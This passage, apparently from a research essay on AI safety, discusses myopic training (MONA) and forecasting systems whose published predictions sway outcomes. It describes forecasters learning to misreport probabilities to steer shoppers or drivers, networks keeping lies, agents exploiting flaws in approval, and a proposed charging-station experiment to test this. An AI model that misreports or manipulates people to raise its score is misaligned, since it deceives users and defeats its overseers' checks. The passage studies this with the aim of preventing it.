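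Like other myopic training, MONA wouldn't stop the shortage office from announcing 80% instead of 60%. To prevent that, the office would have to replace the score with a judgement the overseer makes before the week is over. But an overseer who wants people to stock up might approve of an alarming forecast because of its effects. The forecaster would then learn to influence shoppers in whatever way the overseer considered useful. This is safer than letting the forecaster choose how to influence them, but the forecaster would still have an incentive to do so.

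### A forecaster that can move its own outcomes

In all three lines of research, blocking a route removed the reward for using it, and behaviour that depended on that reward became rarer or didn't appear. The behaviour that remained had other causes. Hudson's network kept some of its old lies because the client rarely tested them, the myopic language models still produced hidden states that helped with later words, and MONA's agents could still exploit flaws in the approval.

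None of these experiments tested a capable predictor that trains on live questions and whose published predictions affect the answers, which is the case that matters most for an oracle. Hudson's predictors did influence outcomes, but they were small, and only a formula responded to their predictions. The language models in Wu and colleagues' experiments predicted text they couldn't change. MONA's agents took actions in simulated tasks. Language models trained as forecasters learned mostly from questions that were already settled.

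Such an experiment would need many questions that resolve quickly and have separate audiences. For example, an app could make hourly forecasts of whether each of 1,000 charging stations for electric cars will be full in an hour, and drivers would decide where to go partly based on these forecasts. One copy of the forecaster would train by policy gradients on the score of each forecast it published, which includes the influence term. Another copy would publish one sampled forecast and train on the score of a different one, which leaves the term out. Researchers could measure how strongly drivers respond by withholding some forecasts at random. The app would make 24,000 forecasts a day, so even a small effect might become measurable within weeks.

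The comparison tests the block only if the copy with the influence term learns to misreport. If neither copy misreports, the forecaster may have been unable to work out how drivers respond. If only the copy with the influence term misreports, the researchers could move the blocked copy to a city where drivers respond differently, keep its weights fixed, and check whether it reports accurate probabilities there or searches for forecasts that would improve its score.
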